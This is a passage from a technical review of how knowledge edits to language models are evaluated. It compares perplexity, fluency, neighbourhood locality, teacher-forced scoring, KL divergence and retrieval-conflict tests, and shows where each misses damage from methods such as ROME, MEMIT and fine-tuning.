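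Average perplexity is much more sensitive, because perplexity has no upper limit. The single worst edit to GPT-2 XL would raise the mean over all 21,919 edits from about 68 to 77. But a rise in the mean could come from one ruined model or from slight damage to many, so it is better to report the highest perplexity, or the number of models above a threshold.

### Runs of hard and normal edits

Yang and colleagues next applied the 107 harmful edits in sequence to each model. Separately, they did the same with 107 other CounterFact edits chosen at random, which they called normal. They measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences. With the harmful edits, nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits.

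There were two exceptions. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT ended at a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits had succeeded, so its perplexity stayed low partly because MEMIT had changed little. Capped fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 269, which is below the threshold but still a fivefold increase.

The results for LLaMA-2 after 107 edits show how the editors differed. Task scores are in per cent.

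| Edits | Editor | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.3 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| Normal | Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | MEND | 44,600 | 51.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | ROME | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| Normal | MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | Fine-tuning | 2,120 | 58.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | MEND | 40,700 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 |
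| Hard | ROME | 119 billion | 54.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model on both normal and hard edits, while ROME did almost no harm on normal edits but ruined it on hard ones. Yang and colleagues group MEMIT with ROME, but after MEMIT's normal edits the model lost over 90% of its Natural Questions score, even though its perplexity rose only to 100. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 therefore identifies ruined models but misses some badly damaged ones. Above the threshold, the exact value is not very informative, since the model with a perplexity of 119 billion did about as well on PIQA as the one at 40,700.

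ROME's normal run is hard to reconcile with the tests by Li and colleagues, in which 50 ROME edits left LLaMA-2 close to chance on MMLU. The normal set contains no hard edits, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. Only 21 in 21,919 edits collapse LLaMA-2, so a random set of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing one. Some edits may harm only a model that has already been edited, or the two groups may have configured ROME differently. Their results also differ for MEND. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-2's benchmark scores stayed flat through 1,000 MEND edits.

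### The fluency and consistency scores

Before perplexity came into use, most researchers checked an edited model's writing with two scores from the original ROME experiments. The fluency score measures repetition. The tester has the model continue a prompt about the edited subject, counts the two-word and three-word sequences in the result, and computes the entropy of each distribution:

Hₙ = −Σ fₙ(w) log₂ fₙ(w)

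Here fₙ(w) is the share of all n-word sequences that are the sequence w. Entropy is high when a text contains many different sequences and low when it uses a few of them over and over. The formula that Liu and colleagues used gives H₃ twice the weight of H₂. Published scores are usually near 600, which corresponds to

Fluency = 100 × (H₂ + 2H₃) / 3

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, asked a model with 1,000 MEMIT edits which language Louis Bonaparte spoke, and it repeated "Dutch language" until it reached the length limit. That text has only two different pairs of adjacent words, "Dutch language" and "language Dutch", in nearly equal numbers, so H₂ is about 1. H₃ is also about 1, and the fluency score is about 100. A 100-word text in which no pair of adjacent words occurs twice scores 662.

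A random list of 100 different words also scores 662, because the formula doesn't measure grammar or meaning. A collapsed model that writes varied nonsense can therefore score as fluent.

The consistency score compares the model's text with reference texts about other subjects that really have the new object. For an edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, these would describe organisations based in Glasgow. The tester represents each text as a list of word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

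cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Papers usually multiply it by 100. Word order has no effect, so a text that mentions the new object and related terms often enough can score well without making sense.

Yang and colleagues compared both scores with perplexity for two ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, each made on its own. One edit changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple program, to Microsoft, and the other changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto.

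| Edit | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to Microsoft | 6,275 | 54.6 | 612 | 69.1 |
| Vanderbilt to Toronto | 68.4 | 70.8 | 643 | 43.7 |

The Motion edit caused the model to collapse, yet the collapsed model's fluency score was only 5% below that of the healthy model, and its consistency score was much higher. Its locality score was perfect, so that metric did not reveal the collapse either.

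Fluency is also a weak measure of damage after long sequences of edits. In *LyapLock*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, 100 at a time. ROME lowered the model's fluency only from 622 to 615, but consistency fell from 29.6 to 2.9, so the text no longer had much to do with the subject. Their own editor, which increases the protection of old associations whenever the accumulated error on them exceeds a limit, ended with nearly the same fluency, 618, but a consistency of 40.9.

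On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, damage did show up as repetition. Fluency fell from 635 to 499 after editing with MEMIT and to 176 with RECT. A low fluency score is therefore good evidence of damage, though a normal score is only weak evidence that the model is intact.

### Repetition and perplexity in newer models

Park and colleagues measured repetition more directly, by counting the repeated sequences of one to four words in each answer to an edited prompt. They made 1,000 edits to instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral-7B. The last column of the table is the average score on five tests, which cover common sense, trivia, exam questions, predicting the end of a passage, and writing code. EMMET is a version of ROME that edits many facts at once, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

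| Model | Editor | Repetition | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | None | 11.1 | 49.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | MEMIT | 13.1 | 47.1 |
| LLaMA-3 | EMMET | 29.3 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA-3 | FT-M | 128.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | None | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 6.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral | EMMET | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| Mistral | FT-M | 8.5 | 43.5 |

EMMET reduced Mistral's general ability by 70% but barely changed how much it repeated itself. On LLaMA-3, the fine-tuned model repeated itself far more than the EMMET model but did better on the tests. Averages also obscured individual failures. MEMIT's mean repetition count on either model was close to the unedited model's, but the "Dutch language" answer had a count of 183.

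Other recent checks have a similar limitation. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) uses a detector that flags answers that are dominated by one token, are full of repeated sequences, or end in a loop. The detector is deliberately limited to extreme cases, so it would miss nonsense that isn't repetitive.

For the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo computed the fluency score on the same 100 prompts before and after batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits. They limited every continuation to 64 tokens, which is useful because longer texts can reach higher entropy. LLaDA's fluency stayed near its original value, and Dream's showed no systematic decline. Both models' benchmark scores were also stable, and the two results together are stronger evidence than fluency alone.

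An editing method that protects important weights can keep perplexity from rising much over a long sequence of edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalises changes to weights that are important for the model's existing behaviour. The edited model's perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 10.83 after 200 sequential CounterFact edits and 11.11 after 1,000, an increase of 2.6%. Perplexity rose more with AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE (another editor that limits weight changes). With AlphaEdit and RECT, scores also fell on a programming test and a set of difficult science questions, so the perplexity and benchmark results were consistent in this case. The comparison does not include any damage from the first 200 edits.

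### Drift and contradiction in longer passages

An edited model can have normal perplexity and write fluently while getting many more facts wrong than it did before the edit. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, looked for such errors by having edited models write short articles. They used two prompts for each edit. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one prompt would be for an article about the tower and the other for one about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Both prompts listed properties to cover, such as the city and the architect, so that a rater could check the article against known facts.

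In the first stage, computer science students rated passages for 12 edits on seven-point scales. The passages came from the unedited LLaMA-2 7B chat model, the same model after a ROME edit, and people who wrote as if the edit were true. The edited model's passages scored lower than the unedited model's on most questions, including how natural they sounded and how well they agreed with the old facts.

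Some disagreement with old facts is correct, because a tower moved to Rome is no longer in France. The rating instructions gave this as an example of an inconsistency. But the human writers accepted the same false premises and kept more of the old facts than ROME did, so the premises alone do not explain the loss.

For a larger comparison, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings and applied it to articles for 300 single edits. In the chat model's articles about the edited subject, agreement with old facts fell from 3.5 to 1.9 with ROME and 2.0 with MEMIT. Naturalness fell less, from 6.9 to 6.2 with both. Fine-tuning lowered agreement with old facts almost as much, to 2.1, although the paper singles out ROME and MEMIT for "factual drift". Agreement stayed at 3.4 with MEND and with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, but these two methods were less effective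 at making the articles reflect the edit.

The worst-rated articles show what these numbers mean in practice:

- A MEMIT edit moved Milan to Japan. The article began with Milan and then described the government of Tokyo.
- Another MEMIT edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace. The model turned him into a cosplayer born in 1985, while its article about his wife still described a writer.
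- After an edit that made Nintendo the creator of the iPod, the model credited Nintendo in one sentence and Apple in the next.
- When an edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, her teacher also became Polish.

Rosati and colleagues picked these examples from the lowest-rated articles, so they illustrate kinds of error rather than how often each occurs. IKE changes no weights, but it also produced contradictions. With IKE, one article described Guimard as his wife's cousin and the other described him as her husband.

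Scores on the usual short tests barely predicted these problems. Across the edits, their correlations with the ratings for agreement with old facts and for internal consistency were all between −0.08 and 0.05.

The fluency score did worse. Its correlation with the students' ratings of naturalness was −0.57, so texts with more varied word sequences tended to sound less natural. The consistency score had a correlation of only 0.06 with agreement with old facts, but this is a less serious failure because the score is meant to measure agreement with the new fact. Both results come from few passages and from raters who often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.35 overall and 0.21 for naturalness.

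In the original ROME experiments, human readers also noticed a difference that the entropy-based fluency score did not show. ROME and constrained fine-tuning scored almost the same on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4), but 15 volunteers who read texts from both judged ROME's to be somewhat less fluent.

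## Neighbourhood tests of unrelated facts and the damage they miss

A model can write fluently and still have lost facts, so researchers also test facts that an edit should have left alone. The most common test is CounterFact's neighbourhood score. If an edit replaces the true object o with a new object o*, a neighbourhood prompt passes when

P′(o) > P′(o*)

where P′ is the probability that the edited model gives to an answer. The score is the share of prompts that pass. A companion measure, the neighbourhood magnitude, is the average of P′(o) − P′(o*), so it also reflects the size of the gap.

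The test compares the probabilities of only two answers, the original one and the one introduced by the edit. After the edit that changed Motion's manufacturer from Apple to Microsoft, a prompt about another Apple product passes as long as "Apple" stays more probable than "Microsoft". It would pass even if those probabilities were two in a million and one in a million, so that the model almost always gave some other answer.

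A record's ten neighbourhood prompts all compare the same two names, so they are not independent tests. A badly damaged model might give much the same probabilities whatever the prompt. It would then pass all ten if "Apple" happened to be slightly more likely than "Microsoft", and fail all ten otherwise.

### A perfect score for a ruined model

Yang and colleagues' Motion edit caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, with a perplexity of 6,274.74, yet the edit had the highest possible locality score, 1. The Vanderbilt University edit left the model healthy but had a locality score of 0.

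The score of 1 is more misleading than the score of 0. The 0 may be accurate, since an edit can change the answer to a nearby question without harming general ability, and locality tests exist to detect such changes. The 1 is a failure of the test, which missed the collapse even though it required the edited model's output to stay the same, a stricter standard than comparing two answers. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of questions and the simplicity of the task, since completing a short factual prompt uses few of a model's abilities.

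### Few questions from a single source

Nobody can test every input outside an edit's scope, so studies choose a small range of them in advance, as the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Such small samples can miss widespread damage. If an edit had changed 26% of the answers to similar questions, a test of ten independent prompts would still find no change about one time in twenty.

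The choice of questions matters as well as their number. zsRE has one unrelated question per edit, drawn from a huge range of facts. When Meng and colleagues tested five editors on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on these questions stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, the same editors' neighbourhood scores ranged from 30.9% to 75.4%. They concluded that the zsRE score is insensitive to damage, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects, which random questions rarely cover.

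Neighbourhood prompts are better targeted, but they come from the same collection as the edits, so a score may not carry over to other facts. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how many unrelated predictions stayed the same after 3,000 edits. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the editor UltraEdit preserved 12.9% of them on CounterFact and 74.9% on zsRE. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that scores also varied by subject. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave LLaMA-3 8B a locality score near 80% on facts about places but only about 50% on facts about art.

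These comparisons change both the edits and the test questions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made one comparison that varies only the edits. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 edits taken from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and tested locality with the same pool of unrelated questions that zsRE uses. One editor they tested, WISE, stores edits in a separate memory and routes each prompt to either that memory or the original weights. After 1,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-2, WISE preserved every unrelated answer when the edits came from zsRE, but only 18.4% when they came from QAEdit.

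A likely reason is that zsRE's unrelated questions and many of QAEdit's edits both read like search queries, which would make them harder for a router to tell apart. If so, WISE's perfect score on zsRE depended on the edits and test questions being written in different styles. Reporting locality separately for several sources and subject areas would expose this kind of dependence.

### Questions that follow a mention of the edited fact

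Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that mentioning that subject can change the answers to quite different questions, a problem they call "loud facts". They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it would say the Louvre is in Rome. When a text had just mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

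Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. For an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French. The table gives neighbourhood scores after single edits, in per cent.

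| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+ than on the ordinary prompts, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME scored 30 points below the unedited model on CounterFact+, MEMIT 23 and constrained fine-tuning 9. On the ordinary prompts, the gaps were only 4, 1 and 4 points. On GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning had the lowest neighbourhood score of the three editors on the ordinary prompts but the highest on CounterFact+.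 It was not the best editor overall, because its edits carry over less well to reworded prompts.

With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the neighbourhood magnitude fell from 0.04 to −0.38, which means the wrong answer was on average 38 percentage points more probable than the right one. Later experiments link this failure to excessive attention to the edited subject.

CounterFact+ tests a realistic situation, since people who edit a fact are likely to use the model for texts about that subject. Hsueh and colleagues include a similar test, called Distract Neighbor, in their comparison of editors. But Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only single edits with one added sentence, so the size of the effect in a long conversation is unknown.

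### Answers supplied during scoring

Many answers are several tokens long. The usual scoring code uses teacher forcing, which places the correct answer after the question and checks, at each position, whether the model's most probable next token matches, instead of having the model write the answer itself. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model is given "Massachusetts" before it predicts the next word, which makes "Institute" likely whatever the question was. A model that would have started with a wrong word still gets credit for the rest.

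Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much credit teacher forcing gives to wrong answers. They ran the unedited LLaMA-3 8B on 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and a second model judged that it answered only 33% correctly. On the questions it got wrong, teacher forcing still counted 37.6% of the tokens as correct, almost as many as the 40.6% on questions it got right.

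In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues replaced this procedure with ordinary question answering. The model receives an instruction with the question, writes its own answer and stops where it normally would. Another language model judges the answer. The table compares locality (in per cent) under the two procedures for LLaMA-3 8B with edits from QAEdit. FT-M is the form of fine-tuning that Park and colleagues also tested.

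| Editor | One edit, answer supplied | One edit, free answer | 1,000 sequential edits, answer supplied | 1,000 sequential edits, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 91.7 | 61.0 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.2 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.4 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GRACE's perfect scores came with hardly any working edits: its edit success with free answers was about 2%.

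Yang and colleagues describe the side effects of single edits as minor. That description fits ROME and MEMIT better than FT-M, which changed 39% of the unrelated answers after one edit. After a single CounterFact edit, it preserved only 13.8% of the unrelated answers. For most editors, the damage from 1,000 edits was clear under either test procedure. The exception was WISE, where supplying the answers during testing made a badly damaged model look moderately good.

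Free answers can score higher than supplied ones. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, WISE's locality on LLaMA-3 was 62.1% with supplied answers and 91.2% with free ones. A judge can accept a reworded answer with the same meaning, whereas token matching counts the new wording as a change.

The new procedure differs from the old one in several ways, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference only on edit success. For ROME on LLaMA-3, edit success started at 98.5%. It fell to 93.0% with an instruction added to the prompt, to 85.1% when the model wrote its own tokens, and to 78.3% with a judge. The largest drop, to 55.6%, came from letting the answer run to its natural end instead of cutting it off at the length of the correct one. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the answer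 off there hides such errors, and it would also hide them in answers about unrelated facts.

### Comparing whole distributions

Even a free answer records only one of the many things a model might have said. An edit can halve the probability of the right answer without changing which answer comes first. To detect such shifts, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared the model's full distribution over the next token before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

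D = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. D has no upper limit and is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged.

Suppose there are only three possible answers to a question about an Apple product. The unedited model gives 60% to Apple, 30% to Sony and 10% to Microsoft. After the Motion edit, it gives 20% to Apple, 70% to Sony and 10% to Microsoft. The neighbourhood prompt passes because Apple is still more likely than Microsoft, although the model now usually answers "Sony". The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.41.

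Because KL values are hard to interpret, Liu and colleagues added a measure on a percentage scale, the top-k overlap:

overlap = |Sₖ ∩ Sₖ′| / k

Sₖ and Sₖ′ are the sets of the k most probable next tokens before and after the edit. With k = 1, the average overlap over many questions is the share of questions for which the most probable token stays the same. Both measures use the model's prediction immediately after the question, so the tester does not have to supply any answers, including correct ones for comparison.

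That second advantage matters because a model can pass the two-answer comparison without knowing the fact. Unedited LLaMA-3 passed 81.2% of the comparisons on CounterFact prompts it could not answer correctly, and 97.6% on those it could. As another remedy, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as damaged only if the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

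To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into LLaMA-3 in one MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to old associations. A lower λ allows more interference. All scores below are percentages.

| λ | CounterFact, two-answer score | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, token accuracy | zsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
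| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

At the usual λ of 15,000, the two-answer score fell by less than two points, but the most probable next token changed for nearly a quarter of the prompts. On zsRE, the teacher-forced score improved even though the most probable token changed for more than half of the questions.

Some of the change on zsRE is probably stylistic. The share of LLaMA-3's answers that matched the dataset's word for word rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, which suggests that the edits taught the model to answer in the dataset's brief format. If a model used to begin with "The answer is" and now begins with the name itself, its first token has changed but it has not lost the fact. This is still a side effect, but top-k overlap cannot distinguish it from a lost fact.

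The case against the two-answer score is also weaker on other models. As λ fell from its highest to its lowest setting, the score dropped from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL. It ranked the settings in nearly the same order as KL divergence did. The test somewhat favours KL and top-k overlap, because Liu and colleagues judged each measure by how well it tracked λ's effect inside the edited layers. A measure of total change will track that effect more closely than a measure of right answers.

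KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, whether or not the change does harm. Jeong and colleagues computed it on unrelated CounterFact answers after 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3. UltraEdit and AlphaEdit had similar values, 4.5 and 4.8. But on five general benchmarks, the model edited with UltraEdit averaged 60.8%, close to the unedited model's 62.1%, while the one edited with AlphaEdit averaged 25.5%.

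### Choosing between memory and a retrieved document

All these tests give the model a question and little else. In many applications, a search system also puts documents in the prompt, and some of them contradict what the model learnt in training. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, tested whether editing some facts changes how a model handles such contradictions about other facts.

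Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on questions about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. From 500 candidate questions, he kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three different prompt templates. He wrote four passages for each question. One agreed with the model's answer, and one presented a different answer as a genuine update. The other two presented the different answer as a false claim, one plainly and one with an unsupported appeal to authority. A good model should follow the update and reject the false claims.

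The measurement compares two fixed answers:

M = log P(other answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

Anand then sets the sign so that a positive value always means the model follows the passage, and calls the result A. The mean of A turned out to be a poor summary because A rose for some facts and fell for others. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the mean on plain false claims fell by only 2.70, but the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56, which means the model was treating different cases more alike.

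A smaller spread is not harmful in itself, so Anand also measured errors, assuming a system that answers only when A is far from zero. Anand ranked the decisions by the size of A and plotted the error rate as the system answered more of them. The area under this curve (AURC) is low if the most confident decisions are mostly right. Scaling every A by the same factor doesn't change AURC, so AURC rises only if editing reorders the decisions.

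The main control was random noise of the same size as the edits, added to the same layers. Anand also added noise at five levels of severity to measure how much harm general damage does. The table shows the results after 1,000 edits. He chose the "Cautious LoRA" setting only for its edit success and locality. The spread is the standard deviation of A on plain false claims, relative to the unedited model.

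| Version | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread of A | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise of matched size | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Most severe noise | 37.25 | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

With cautious LoRA, the model's MMLU score did not change, but AURC rose about twenty times as much as with matched noise. LoRA made the model stick more to its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it follow passages more often, but both made its confidence a worse guide to which answer was right.

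The LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged but tripled perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96, a sign of general damage. Noise that raised perplexity to a similar level, 25.97, increased AURC by 0.088, most of the increase seen with LoRA. Anand replies that this noise also ruined the MMLU score, while LoRA did not. But the MMLU scores are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test could have missed a small loss.

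The MEMIT results are stronger evidence that the harm is specific to editing. Anand compared MEMIT with noise that did slightly more general damage, lowering the MMLU score to 56.5% and raising perplexity to 12.44. MEMIT still reduced the spread of A far more. On plain false claims, the ratio differed by 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45).

Another control scrambled the edits by training each one towards a different fact's answer. With a more aggressive LoRA setting, 100 scrambled edits shrank the spread of A as much as 100 real ones did. Anand therefore treats that shrinkage as an effect of fine-tuning in general. He lists no scrambled version of cautious LoRA among the models he tested, so the same explanation could apply to the cautious LoRA result.

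The cautious LoRA result held up when the test questions shared no relation with the edits, when Anand reworded them, and when he used zsRE instead. It also appeared on Mistral-7B, but its size depended heavily on the order of the edits. Three runs with the same 1,000 edits in different orders raised AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

Anand also looked for the layer responsible. MEMIT had changed five layers, so he saved the five weight changes and applied them to the original model in different combinations. Applying any one change alone left the spread of A between 0.97 and 1.03 times its original value, so no single layer produced the effect. Leaving out any one change gave a spread between 0.79 and 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the full update. The five separate reductions total about 0.03, but the changes together reduce the spread by 0.38, so the effects of the layers do not simply add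 up.

Finally, Anand let the models write their own answers with real retrieval. The document collection held one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question, plus 600 irrelevant ones. He ran the search once and gave every model the same three documents, so differences in accuracy came from the models. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with cautious LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. If all 174 questions were used, that is a drop from 103 correct answers to 82 and 79.

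Every question in this test came with all three competing documents, so losses in normal use would probably be smaller. Anand reports accuracies for the unedited and edited models but not for the noise controls, so it is unclear how much of the fall an equally large random disturbance would cause. The value of A after editing helped predict which questions the LoRA model would get wrong, but for MEMIT it was little better than chance.

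### Which tests would have caught which damage

KL divergence or top-k overlap would very probably have exposed the collapse after the Motion edit, even with only a few prompts, because a model that can no longer predict ordinary text is unlikely to keep its old predictions after a factual question. Free-form answers would also have revealed it, as would perplexity, which takes little compute to measure. Adding the edited fact to the prompt would not have been enough, because a collapsed model can still pass a test that only compares the probabilities of two names. Neighbourhood tests can also miss damage after many edits. In Anand's experiments, three of the five combinations of model and editor, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100% and neighbourhood locality looked normal.

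Loud facts are harder to detect, because KL divergence reveals them only with the right prompts. On GPT-J's ordinary neighbourhood prompts, MEMIT's divergence was less than a third of constrained fine-tuning's. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited fact in front of the same prompts, MEMIT's divergence rose elevenfold, to almost twice that of constrained fine-tuning. Detecting errors that come later in an answer, like the one about April Fools' Day, requires letting the model answer freely and at natural length, because KL divergence and top-k overlap, as Liu and colleagues use them, measure only the first token.

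The harm Anand found would have been easy to miss with any of these methods. Perplexity gave a clear warning for cautious LoRA but not for MEMIT, where it rose by only 17%, less than with noise that barely affected the spread of A. KL divergence on prompts with documents might have shown that the model had changed, but not that it had become worse at telling a genuine update from a false claim. To find that out, a tester has to supply conflicting documents and know which the model should follow.

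## Tests on other entities that share a relation or a name

Locality tests measure how many unrelated answers an edit changes, but not why it changes those answers and not others. Researchers have looked for spillover between entities that share a relation, share words in their names, or are linked through other facts. For example, after an edit that changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, the model might name the wrong capital for Spain (the same relation), make mistakes about the Tour de France (a name containing "France"), or give the wrong height for the Eiffel Tower (linked to the edit through Paris).

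A fact can be connected to an edit in several ways at once. If the edit is about France, the Tour de France shares a word with the subject and also takes place there, so an error about the race would not show which connection mattered. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that records these overlaps. It has about 311,000 edits, each with a locality question that may share the edit's subject, relation or object, a combination of them, or none. After single edits to three models, answers were less stable on questions that shared both the relation and the object than on questions that shared only the object. Questions that ran through a chain of facts were no harder than direct ones, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because longer questions overlap less with the wording of the edit.

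### Questions that share the edited relation

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one odd text at a time, repeating it over 20 to 40 training steps. After training on a text that claimed people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

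The team wrote 1,320 such texts around 12 keywords, which were all colours, places, jobs or foods. For each text they computed a priming score:

S = average over test prompts x of P′(w | x) / P(w | x)

Here w is the keyword, and P and P′ are its probabilities before and after training. The test prompts come from the keyword's own theme, so the prompts for the vermilion text are about the colours of other things. The effect was much weaker on prompts from other themes, such as jobs or countries. This difference matters because general damage to the model would not make "vermilion" more likely mainly in questions about colour. But the score is a ratio, so it can be large even when the keyword remains an unlikely answer. For example, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100.

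Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50–95% with two methods. One rewrites the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually. The other discards the largest parameter updates, whereas RECT keeps the updates that are largest relative to the original weights.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar leak involving a number. After fine-tuning on the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, a model gave "79" as their running speed and the distance they travelled. Those questions were also about mammals, so the shared subject may have contributed. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) applies this kind of test to bias by editing a model's fact about one person's native language and then asking about other people's.

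Questions about the same relation usually share words too. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) separated relation from wording by testing LLaMA-3 8B with two sets of prompts after 2,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits. One set put other entities into the sentence used for the edit, and the other asked for the same unrelated facts in wording as different as possible from that sentence.

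Similar wording made spillover more likely, but reworded prompts were also affected. The most probable next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts with the edit's wording and 49.3% of the reworded ones. New objects from edits to the same relation appeared among the 50 most probable tokens for 8.5% of the prompts with the edit's wording and 4.3% of the reworded ones.

### Links through other facts

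Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, ran the largest test of links between facts. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 100,015 entities, 39 relations and 432,562 facts that they checked against Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. The graph includes only questions with one correct or clearly primary answer, so a different answer is more likely to be a real error.

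Each update taught a model a false fact, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The training data contained 150 questions about that fact. To protect the model's other knowledge, it also included 400 questions about distant facts and 100 from other domains. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on four open models: Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. They tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, counting only those the model had answered correctly before the update. The flip rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly afterward.

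Across about 139,000 tests, 36% of the facts flipped. The rate was 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma. Gemma, the largest model, had the lowest overall flip rate, although Zhang and colleagues describe larger models as less stable over long distances.

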